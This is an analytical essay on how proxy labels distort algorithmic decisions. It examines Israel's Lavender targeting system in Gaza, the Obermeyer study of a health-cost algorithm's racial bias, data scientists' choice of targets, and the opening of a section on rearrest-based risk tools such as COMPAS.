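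The army's analysts therefore gave the system data on known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Being on the list of known operatives stood in for being a fighter, and the system looked for features that the people on the list shared.

None of the officers gave a full list of these features. The examples that news reports usually repeat come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that the investigation attributes to the commander of Unit 8200. The book explains how to build a similar machine but doesn't mention Lavender. Its examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The first uses contact as a proxy for shared purpose, and the other two use frequent changes as a proxy for trying to hide. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used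 in Gaza, including Lavender, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, though it cautioned that Lavender's precise inputs were not fully known.

War changes how well such habits distinguish militants from other people. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of militants and 5% of other people change phones every few months. A change of phone then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by six. Once people are fleeing their homes, losing phones and borrowing their relatives', the shares might be 60% and 50%, and the same habit multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Unless the army retrained the model on wartime data, it would still multiply the odds by six for everyone who changed phones, including half of all civilians.

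The features produce a score, and accounts differ on what it measures. The investigation describes it as the likelihood that someone is a militant. Woodcock, in the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), describes it as the probability of belonging to a militant group or being close to one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes it as the likelihood that a person poses a threat. A commander's brother who has never held a gun should score high under Woodcock's definition but low if the score measures threat.

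The score may also have been used as a proxy for rank. According to Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, Rehak said that the military used scores and other criteria to separate "junior" from "senior" targets, and set a different number of acceptable civilian deaths for each. But the likelihood that someone is a member doesn't indicate how important he is. An army can be certain that one man is a cook in the military wing and unsure whether another is a battalion commander.

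Officers then chose a threshold score. B. said that when nobody left on the list scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more targets. Rehak asks whether the system was finding real dangers or filling quotas. Others describe similar pressure at the top. According to a summary by the Turkish state broadcaster, TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, +972 reported on 30 November 2026 that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, told two days into the war that the army had hit 1,500 targets, asked why it had not hit 5,000. If officers lower the threshold until they have enough names, who counts as an "operative" depends on how many bombs the air force is ready to drop that night.

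B. then checked the sex of each junior target, spending about 20 seconds listening to whether the voice on the phone was a man's. The military wings have no women among their ranks, so a woman's voice meant that the system had probably made a mistake. The check used a man's voice as a proxy for the right man, so it could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. If 10 of every 100 marked people were errors, and women were using 2 of those 10 phones, the check would leave 8 errors among 98 targets. The rule resembles the American use of "military-age male", except that the age limit was loose. One source said that operatives were normally over 17, "but that was not a condition".

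Finally, the army had to find the target. Its surveillance systems linked each person to a family house, and programs including one called "Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of people and alerted an officer when one of them came home. At first the names in these programs included members of Hamas's special forces and people who had entered Israel on 7 October, for whom the army presumably had other evidence. One source said the names eventually included everyone Lavender had marked.

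"Where's Daddy?" used the location of a target's phone as a proxy for the target's own location. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and the air force then bombed that person at home with his family. Lavender's score was based on the original target's past, even though someone else was now carrying the phone. Rehak adds that the military sometimes located people by triangulation, which is less exact than GPS. According to the +972 article that TRT Haber summarises, the system also tracked the phones of targets' children to detect when their fathers were home.

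The insiders in *Naza* describe a more reliable method, in which officers hacked a target's phone and listened to him talk to his wife and children. They could have learned from this whether they had the right man, and would also have learned who else was in the house.

### Membership, function and participation

Hamas governed Gaza and also fought from it, so its payroll included teachers and police officers as well as gunmen. The law of war treats these people differently, but the heading "Hamas operatives" on a list can cover at least three different properties without distinguishing them.

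Belonging to Hamas in the broad sense, for instance as a ministry clerk, doesn't make someone a lawful target. Civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble, even have special protection.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2009 guidance, counts someone as a member of a non-state armed group for the purposes of targeting only if they have a *continuous combat function*, meaning that their lasting role in the group is to fight. Members can be attacked at any time, even asleep at home, as long as the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. Other lawyers would include everyone in the group's military wing, whatever their job. They would therefore count the group's cook as a target, while the ICRC would treat him as a civilian, but neither view makes a municipal clerk a target.

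Everyone else is a civilian and loses protection only while taking a *direct part in hostilities*. Saito and Godsoe (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, explain that under the ICRC's guidance, an act qualifies only if it is likely to cause sufficient harm, causes it directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. Direct causation means that only one causal step separates the act from the harm. A shopkeeper who reports soldiers' positions to a mortar crew is taking part, but he regains protection once he stops.

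This time limit matters because the army bombed Lavender's targets mostly at night, in their homes, when very few people are taking a direct part in hostilities. The strikes could therefore be lawful only if the targets had a continuous combat function or, on the broader view, currently belonged to the military wing. Evidence that someone had once helped Hamas would not be enough. Yet an officer, A., said that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two. Another source asked whether a person who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, counted as an operative. A model learns whatever answer the people who compiled its training list had in mind, so it can't be used to settle this question.

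### How the label widened

The source who had worked with the data science team said its members used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. They trained Lavender partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom this source did not consider militants, and on civil defence workers.

Adding these people puts them at risk, along with others who behave similarly. A rescue worker takes calls at all hours, drives towards places that have just been bombed and talks to the police. If the model learns to associate this pattern with operatives, it will also give high scores to ambulance drivers and hospital porters whom nobody put on the list. The source made the same point, saying the choice meant including "many people with a civilian communication profile".

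Officers also widened the label after training whenever they lowered the threshold. B. said that the system then began to suggest police officers and civil defence staff, on whom it would be "a shame to waste bombs" because they didn't really endanger soldiers. So even an officer who trusted the system could see that many of the people it marked lacked the property that mattered. An army can reverse this widening by raising the threshold, but that may not correct for a bad training list, because people who resemble the rescue workers on it may score above even a high threshold.

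Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that "wrong" is a misleading word for many of Lavender's results, because the system applied its operators' lax definition of a target on a large scale. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise lists loose definitions of a military target separately from the system's error margin. A model that reproduced a loose definition perfectly would have an error margin of zero.

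### Learning from known members only

Most classifiers learn from examples of both kinds, such as emails that people have marked as spam or as wanted. An army has a list of people it believes are militants but rarely a list of people it knows are not. Woodcock and Rehak say that Lavender deals with this through *positive-unlabeled learning*, in which a model learns from some confirmed cases and a much larger group whose status is unknown. This fits Colonel Yoav's slides, which show a machine that learns the features of existing Hamas operatives from data and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them.

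The method works by training a model to tell people on the list from everyone else. If the list contains only real members, the chance that someone is on it equals the chance that this person is a member times the chance that the army already knows about a member with the same features. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, discusses the convenient assumption that the known members are a random sample of all members. The army is then equally likely to know about any member. If c is that chance, then for a person with features x:

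P(labelled | x) = c · P(member | x)

The probability of being on the list is now proportional to the probability of being a member, so the ranking is correct, as it is for any label that catches a fixed share of true cases. Nobody has to compile a list of confirmed civilians. But the army can't work out c, the share of members who are on the list, from the list alone, so a score of 80 need not mean an 80% chance of being a militant.

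The known members were almost certainly not a random sample. According to B., Israel had tracked only senior operatives, and then used Lavender to find junior ones. Senior operatives have different contacts and habits from junior ones. Ministry employees are also easier to identify than fighters who hide, which may be one reason they ended up in the data.

The hypothetical figures below show what happens when an army mainly knows the members who are easiest to detect.

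| | Often in contact with known members | Rarely use a phone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual members | 300 (30%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Members already on the list | 240 | 250 |
| Chance of being on the list | 24% | 2.5% |

People who rarely use a phone are more likely to be members, but the model scores well-connected people nearly ten times as high. If officers set the threshold to include only the well-connected group, they will mark 700 civilians and 300 members. They will also underestimate how many members they have missed, because testing the model against the list reproduces the list's bias. In that test, the model catches 240 of the 490 known members, or 49%, but it actually catches only 300 of all 5,300 members, or 6%.

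Researchers can correct for this, but only by making other assumptions. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) shows that a model can learn even from very unrepresentative examples of members, as long as non-members behave the same way in the training data as they do where the model is used. If the army collected much of its training data before the war, that condition failed in October 2023, when the bombing drove civilians from their homes and changed how they used their phones.

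Such models are also hard to evaluate. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes that many methods are tuned on test data that include confirmed negatives, which people who need positive-unlabeled learning don't have. The army dealt with this by having people check some of the results by hand.

### What the 10% error rate measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly, and the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said that from then on, "mistakes were treated statistically".

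Taking a random sample of the marked people is a sound way to estimate precision, and the NSA's slides don't report doing this for SKYNET. If Lavender marked 3,700 of about 2.3 million people by mistake, its false alarm rate was about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% that the NSA measured for one version of its courier detector. Lavender's precision could still be 90% because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

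The figure of 3,700 is 10% of the 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak. Sampling error alone makes this estimate fairly uncertain. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the error rate for the whole list could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people.

The calculation is also valid only if the sample came from a list with the same threshold. B. said that the numbers "changed all the time" because they depended on where officers set the threshold. Lowering it adds people with lower scores, and a larger share of them should be errors. If 10% of the first 10,000 people were errors and 30% of the next 27,000 were, the list would contain 9,100 errors. The error rate would also have to stay the same as people moved and exchanged phones. Utrecht University reports that its researcher Marijn Hoijtink has voiced concern about an accuracy figure that Israeli intelligence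 said it had tested once, early in the campaign.

The 3,700 figure also doesn't measure how many people the army killed by mistake, since the army marked more people than it attacked. The officers' accounts differ on how long the attacks lasted. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender after about two weeks, and that a few weeks later everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking programs. If E. is right, the army may have acted on only a small part of the list. B. said that "we took out thousands of people".

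A bigger problem is that the investigation is inconsistent about what the staff counted as an error. It says in one place that they checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and in another that the mistaken 10% were not in its military wing. Suppose that, of 100 marked people, 70 belong to the military wing, 20 are police officers or rescue workers on Hamas's payroll, and 10 have no connection to it. The error rate is 10% if affiliation is enough and 30% if only the military wing counts. Widening the definition therefore makes the system look more accurate while putting more civilians on the list. Even membership in the military wing doesn't establish a continuous combat function.

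The officers didn't say what evidence the staff used either. If the staff looked at the same phone records and contacts that had produced the score, they would tend to agree with it, which would be a form of the circular evaluation that weakened SKYNET's results.

This check would miss some errors. Staff who confirmed that a name belonged to a Hamas member had not confirmed that he would still have his phone when the air force looked for him. If the name is right 90% of the time and the phone is still with its owner 90% of the time, both are right only 81% of the time. According to the investigation, bombs sometimes fell when the target was not inside, because officers had not verified in real time that he was still there.

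The error rate also doesn't count the other people in the house. A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If every target were such a case, about 92% of the people in the attacked houses would be civilians with a system that had 90% precision, and about 91% with a perfect system. The choice to attack people at home, often with unguided bombs, affected the number of civilian deaths far more than Lavender's errors did. This fits the argument in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional.

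Later records can't correct the estimate if the army assumes that its targets were militants. According to TRT Haber, the +972 article of November 2026 reports that the army recorded everyone marked by the algorithm and killed in a strike as a "terrorist", which makes the system's mistakes impossible to check. The American rule for counting military-age men had the same effect. The article also reports that by August 2026 the Israeli army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks.

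### The case for Lavender and the replies to it

The military says that an analyst must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful to attack. This is compatible with much of what the officers said, because staff under pressure can ignore a written rule. The software could also be both a database that cross-references intelligence and a model that scores people. The main disagreement is about what analysts did before they approved a strike. Records of how long they spent on each target and which files they opened could settle it, but the military hasn't published any.

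Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and said everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October. Another thought it reasonable to spend an officer's time verifying senior commanders but not junior militants, and to accept the resulting mistakes. A. considered it clearly lawful to kill any Hamas soldier, but objected to the number of civilians the army was willing to kill with him.

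In an opinion article for Israel National News, summarised in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, the writer Amy Neustein argues that American forces had almost twenty years in Afghanistan to study their targets, while Israel was under pressure to free more than 240 hostages and finish quickly. Neustein adds that relying only on human checks might have pushed the army towards less precise methods, and that human analysts also have biases and make errors. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues more generally that well-designed AI could recognise protected buildings faster and more accurately than officers can, and that existing law is well equipped to deal with the technology.

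Lavender's error rate should be compared with that of human analysts, but nobody has published an error rate for analysts judging the same people. The army calculated the 90% accuracy figure by treating its analysts' judgments as correct, so the figure can't show how often the analysts were wrong. The figure is also unreliable if those analysts were too biased to choose targets.

Critics also dispute what the system was for. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* that overreliance on such systems gives the devastation a veneer of rationality. *The use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the law of targeting* (Andersin,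 2025) accepts that AI can support military decisions. But according to Altiorem's summary, it says lawful use requires slower decisions, thorough human review and representative training data.

Whether slower review was possible depends partly on how many analysts and how much time the army had. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 46 days, which is long for an army that wants to strike within a week but not for one that expects to fight for months. The law requires "feasible precautions". Woodcock, in University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), describes this standard as open and dependent on commanders' discretion. Even so, an army that could check every name in 46 days would have to explain why waiting was not feasible.

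The argument from time pressure also rests on the assumption that the army had to attack these people at home. In earlier wars it had reserved such attacks for senior commanders. In October 2023, the army could have left a junior member of Hamas alone until he took up arms, when soldiers would have had much better evidence that he was a fighter. The alternative to Lavender may therefore have been to wait, rather than to have a tired analyst make the same decision more slowly.

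## Health costs used as a measure of health need

Hospitals record both what patients' care costs and how ill the patients are, so researchers can compare cost, the proxy label, with a much closer measure of health need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, Science, 2019) made this comparison for a commercial algorithm that ranked patients for extra care. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

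### The programme and the algorithm

Care management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so a hospital can enrol only a few people. Ideally it would choose those who would gain most, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy algorithms to find them. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply these algorithms to about 200 million people a year.

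The algorithm in the study used a patient's insurance claims data from the previous year, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. Its developers had deliberately excluded race. The label was total medical spending in the year after those claims. Patients above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the hospital sent information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

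Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, claims and health records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital had taken on these patients under risk-based contracts, which make its income depend partly on what their care costs. The main sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white. All had insurance. The researchers compared each patient's score with the patient's costs in the following year and with the patient's health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions, laboratory results and blood pressure.

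### Equal costs and unequal health

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function than white patients with the same scores. Based on earlier research on blood sugar and mortality, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

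The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the algorithm's predictions only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

A score can be accurate for cost but inaccurate for health, as in this simplified example of label bias. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $4,000 of care a year for a white patient and $3,200 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each receive $16,000 of care a year, so a perfect model of cost will give them the same score. Making a model more accurate on cost can't separate them, because their costs are the same.

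In the hospital's records, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Simple averages would not have shown this, because Black patients cost 12% more than white patients overall but had 58% more active chronic conditions.

The two groups also received different kinds of care. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain these differences. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have more trouble travelling to a clinic, taking time off work or finding childcare. They also suggest that race may affect how doctors treat patients and how much patients trust them. In one trial the study cites,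 Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

The study doesn't establish how much each explanation contributes, but either would distort the label, because treatment that a patient never receives doesn't produce a bill. Obermeyer later said, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, that measuring health by cost teaches an algorithm that people's health needs matter only if they see a doctor about them.

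Leaving out race didn't prevent the problem, because a patient's past bills and procedures already reflect the lower spending. In other medical tools, race itself has been the disputed input. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) describes British formulas for kidney function that included a correction for ethnicity, which could affect whether Black patients qualified for specialist care or a transplant. Doctors can stop using such a correction, but the cost algorithm had no comparable input to remove.

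### What the figure of 46.5% means

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that Black patients would make up 46.5% of those above the threshold for automatic enrolment if Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The actual share was 17.7%. Since Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, someone who checked for fair representation might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

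The 46.5% figure came from a simulation, not from an algorithm, though it is widely quoted as the effect of correcting the algorithm. The simulation swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. It used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sicker white patients who had also missed out. The figure therefore measures how large the gap was, but it's a poor forecast of whom a better algorithm would select.

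### Three labels for the same patients

The researchers next trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None used race. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

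| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a developer can't choose between labels by comparing accuracy alone. The industry had been comparing algorithms in much this way. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A model trained to predict health would have been at a disadvantage, however well it identified sick patients.

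Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions made the selected group's share of all costs about a quarter smaller and its share of chronic conditions about two-fifths larger. It also nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. The larger share of chronic conditions is better evidence that the selection improved, because it means the places went to sicker people. The higher proportion of Black patients doesn't show this by itself, since a hospital could also raise it by enrolling healthy Black patients.

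The results also weaken the financial argument for using total cost as the label. Care management can save money mainly by keeping people out of hospital, and the model trained on chronic conditions identified almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%). The model trained on avoidable cost identified more than either, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had a reason to change the label. That model also selected sicker patients than the total-cost model did.

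A hospital that has to keep cost as its label may be able to select patients better by giving the model fewer inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future cost, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the confidential records. One model used 150 inputs. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had.

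This happens because some inputs predict the label better than they predict the property. Suppose two patients have identical diagnoses, but one had twice the medical bills last year because she lives near a specialist clinic. Her past bills help predict high future bills, though she may be no sicker than the other patient. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving an input out of a model that is linear in that input improves predictions of the property if, among otherwise similar patients, the input is related to the label and to the property in opposite directions. Leaving it out also improves predictions if it has no relation to the property. However, their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of past costs, because the larger model also used race, which the commercial algorithm did not. A cost model that uses race can lower the scores of Black patients directly.

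### What doctors did with the scores

Doctors saw the scores together with other information about their patients and could have corrected some of the errors. To test whether they did, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by other rules.

| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
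|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the correction, because the difference between the actual 19.2% and the 18.3% expected from random choice was not statistically significant. The patients who enrolled were also no sicker than patients chosen at random from those with similar scores.

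Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the data don't show, such as knowing who would keep appointments. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, including which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. But the third row of the table suggests that if the hospital had kept the cost score and used the second stage to pick the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of it, the group's share of chronic conditions would have nearly doubled.

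### The label built with the manufacturer

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The two teams then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process and still excluding race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Since they changed little else, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. It also shows that an algorithm's developer can fix such a problem without using race or a special fairness method.

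The 84% figure measures health by the number of chronic conditions. If the health part of the index used similar diagnoses, the new model was partly trained to do well on this test. Laboratory results would have been a more independent check. The study describes the new label as a first step that the researchers hoped to build into a later version of the product. The 84% therefore comes from an experiment, not from a hospital that had adopted the new label.

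### The case for cost, and the trouble with diagnoses

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers already have a price for nearly every treatment they pay for, so the data are inexpensive to obtain, fairly complete, and similar from one hospital to another. Cost also usually reflects severity, whereas a count of conditions gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. For an insurer predicting next year's bill, cost is the property that matters, so no proxy is involved. The error arises when a hospital uses the same cost prediction to decide which patients need a nurse.

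Sicker people generally cost more to treat, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to save money. But they point out that care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, while aiming to prevent the crises that put people in hospital.

Using chronic conditions instead can also mismeasure need, because a condition appears in the records only if someone has diagnosed it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that recorded diagnoses may reflect doctors' judgement and limited resources, and that proxy outcomes may measure access to care instead of disease. This could well have affected the records of patients in the 2019 study, because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker.

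If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap was larger than the reported one. Suppose they had diagnosed 90% of white patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients'. The recorded averages at the enrolment threshold, 3.8 for white patients and 4.8 for Black patients, would then correspond to 4.2 and 6.0 actual conditions, and the gap would be 1.8 conditions instead of 1.0. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the cost score was biased, but it does mean that a model trained on diagnoses may still overlook Black patients, and that its errors would be hard to see in a test that used the same diagnoses.

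Laboratory results are less affected by this problem, since a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on whether a doctor has written "diabetes" in the file. They supported the same conclusion as the diagnoses, which makes that conclusion much more convincing. Still, a patient has a result only if someone orders the test, and instruments can be biased. According to the 2026 review, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have given systematically different readings across racial groups.

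The reason to give a patient a place in the program is the benefit they are expected to get from it. None of the three labels measures that benefit, and even a perfect measure of illness would not. A patient with a terminal disease may be extremely ill and gain little from better coordination, while a less ill patient who keeps missing insulin doses may gain a lot.

### How data scientists choose a target

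The choice of cost seems less strange given how data scientists generally work. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare between September and December 2023. In each hour-long interview, participants first described how they had chosen a target in a past project, then worked through a hypothetical problem.

The title refers to "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things out of whatever is at hand. Textbooks on measurement recommend defining a concept before collecting data on it, but the participants mostly started with existing data and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. They balanced five criteria, which show why total cost was an attractive label.

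| Criterion | What it asks | Total cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target capture the intended concept? | Poorly, where access to care differs |
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it accurately? | Well enough for the industry to adopt it |
| Simplicity | Is it easy to explain and maintain? | Yes, it is a single sum of money |
| Portability | Will it work at other institutions? | Yes, wherever there are insurance claims |
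| Resource requirements | What does it take to obtain and maintain? | Very little, since insurers already collect it |

A single, simple measure, such as a dollar figure, can be easier for people to trust than a combination of several outcomes. One participant built a model of student "engagement" from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. The participant went back to single outcomes that colleagues regarded as "hard data", despite thinking the combined measure was more valid.

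Guerdan and colleagues also identify five strategies that participants used to choose a target. Two closely fit the history of the cost label. In *piggybacking*, a team adopts a target because others have used it for a similar purpose, which saves time and makes results comparable but also passes on any flaws. That would help explain why companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies all came to predict cost. In *composing*, a team combines several outcomes into one target, as Obermeyer's group and the manufacturer did with their index. The other three strategies are swapping one outcome for another, refining a definition, and using a readily available outcome after checking it against a better one that is available for only a few people.

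The invented problem for healthcare participants was set in an emergency room. They had to imagine building a model to help staff decide which patients needed attention most, by predicting "medical acuity", or how serious a patient's condition was. The records offered five possible targets:

- admission to hospital
- a return to the emergency room within three days
- death in hospital
- a stay of 12 hours
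- admission to intensive care within 12 hours

The interviewers first told participants how common each outcome was and asked which would be better or worse. They then showed how well models could predict each one and asked again. One participant objected to length of stay because someone might spend 12 hours in the emergency department for reasons that "might not have anything to do with how sick they are", such as crowding or staff shortages.

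The other targets have similar faults. Admission depends partly on whether a bed is free. A patient whom doctors save from a heart attack counts as a survivor, so a model trained on hospital deaths may give a low score to emergencies that fast treatment can fix.

Some participants noticed such faults without formal training in measurement. One compared a disease's prevalence in diagnostic codes with its known prevalence, and treated a large mismatch as a reason not to rely on the codes. A hospital could use the same check to find out whether it was underdiagnosing Black patients. Guerdan and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for each criterion at the start, so that teams don't gradually lower their standards for validity. They oppose making teams commit to a target in advance, because people often discover a flaw only by working with the data.

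The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited fifteen people through their own professional networks, and heard only the data scientists' side of decisions that doctors, teachers and managers had also influenced.

### Changes since 2019

The clearest change has been in the advice available to hospitals and insurers. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, tells them to first state what information an ideal algorithm would provide, and then measure bias. The center had worked with dozens of organisations and found biased algorithms throughout healthcare, according to TechTarget's *4 Strategies for Addressing, Avoiding AI Algorithmic Bias in Healthcare*. Medical Device Network summarises the recommended steps as listing every algorithm in use, screening each one, correcting or scrapping biased ones, and setting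 up a system to prevent new problems.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for regulators to apply the same idea. They would check whether an algorithm's scores predict its ideal target accurately and equitably, without examining its code or inputs, so companies could keep their trade secrets. The cost algorithm would have failed this test. But the test requires a measure of the ideal target. Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory results from a hospital, while an insurer may have only claims.

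In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. It requires health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost algorithm would be covered because it used age and sex, but a search based on inputs wouldn't identify the source of the bias, which was the label. If the developers had also removed age and sex, the search could have missed the algorithm altogether.

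Researchers have continued to use the 2019 data to develop ways of detecting bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a technique that could identify the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. However, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether algorithms already in use were biased. Researchers also still often measure health by medical spending or by how frequently people use health services, according to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*.

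## Rearrest used as a measure of reoffending

American judges and parole boards use risk assessment tools to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Police have no record of crimes that nobody detected, so the tools' developers can't observe reoffending itself. They train and test the tools on whether police arrested people again, or courts convicted them again, within a fixed period, often two years. Arrest and conviction records already exist, carry dates and cover nearly everyone a court deals with.

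Most crimes never lead to an arrest. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that in 2019 victims reported about 41% of violent crimes and 33% of property crimes to the police. According to the FBI, police solved about 46% of the violent crimes and 17% of the property crimes they knew of, usually by arresting someone. Multiplying these figures suggests that roughly 19% of violent crimes and 6% of property crimes led to an arrest, though the two agencies define violent crime differently. The share of offenders whom police catch is higher, because someone who commits several crimes can be arrested for any of them.

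Police also arrest people who have committed no crime. A developer can exclude many of these arrests by predicting reconviction instead, but will then also exclude guilty people whose cases failed because a witness didn't appear.

Police catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others. If the share were the same everywhere, a tool trained on arrests would still rank people correctly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a higher share of the black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did. Another study they cite used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often.

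### COMPAS and the dispute over its errors

The best-known of these tools is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now equivant, developed it in 1998 to help prison and probation services manage offenders, and courts later adopted it for bail and sentencing. It produces one score for the risk of any new offence and another for the risk of violence. The formula is a trade secret, but the company says the scores depend largely on criminal history. One defendant's report, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted in 2016, recorded 12 previous arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. Arrests therefore serve as both proxy features and the proxy label, so heavy policing of a neighbourhood can raise its residents' scores and then, by producing more arrests, make those scores look accurate.

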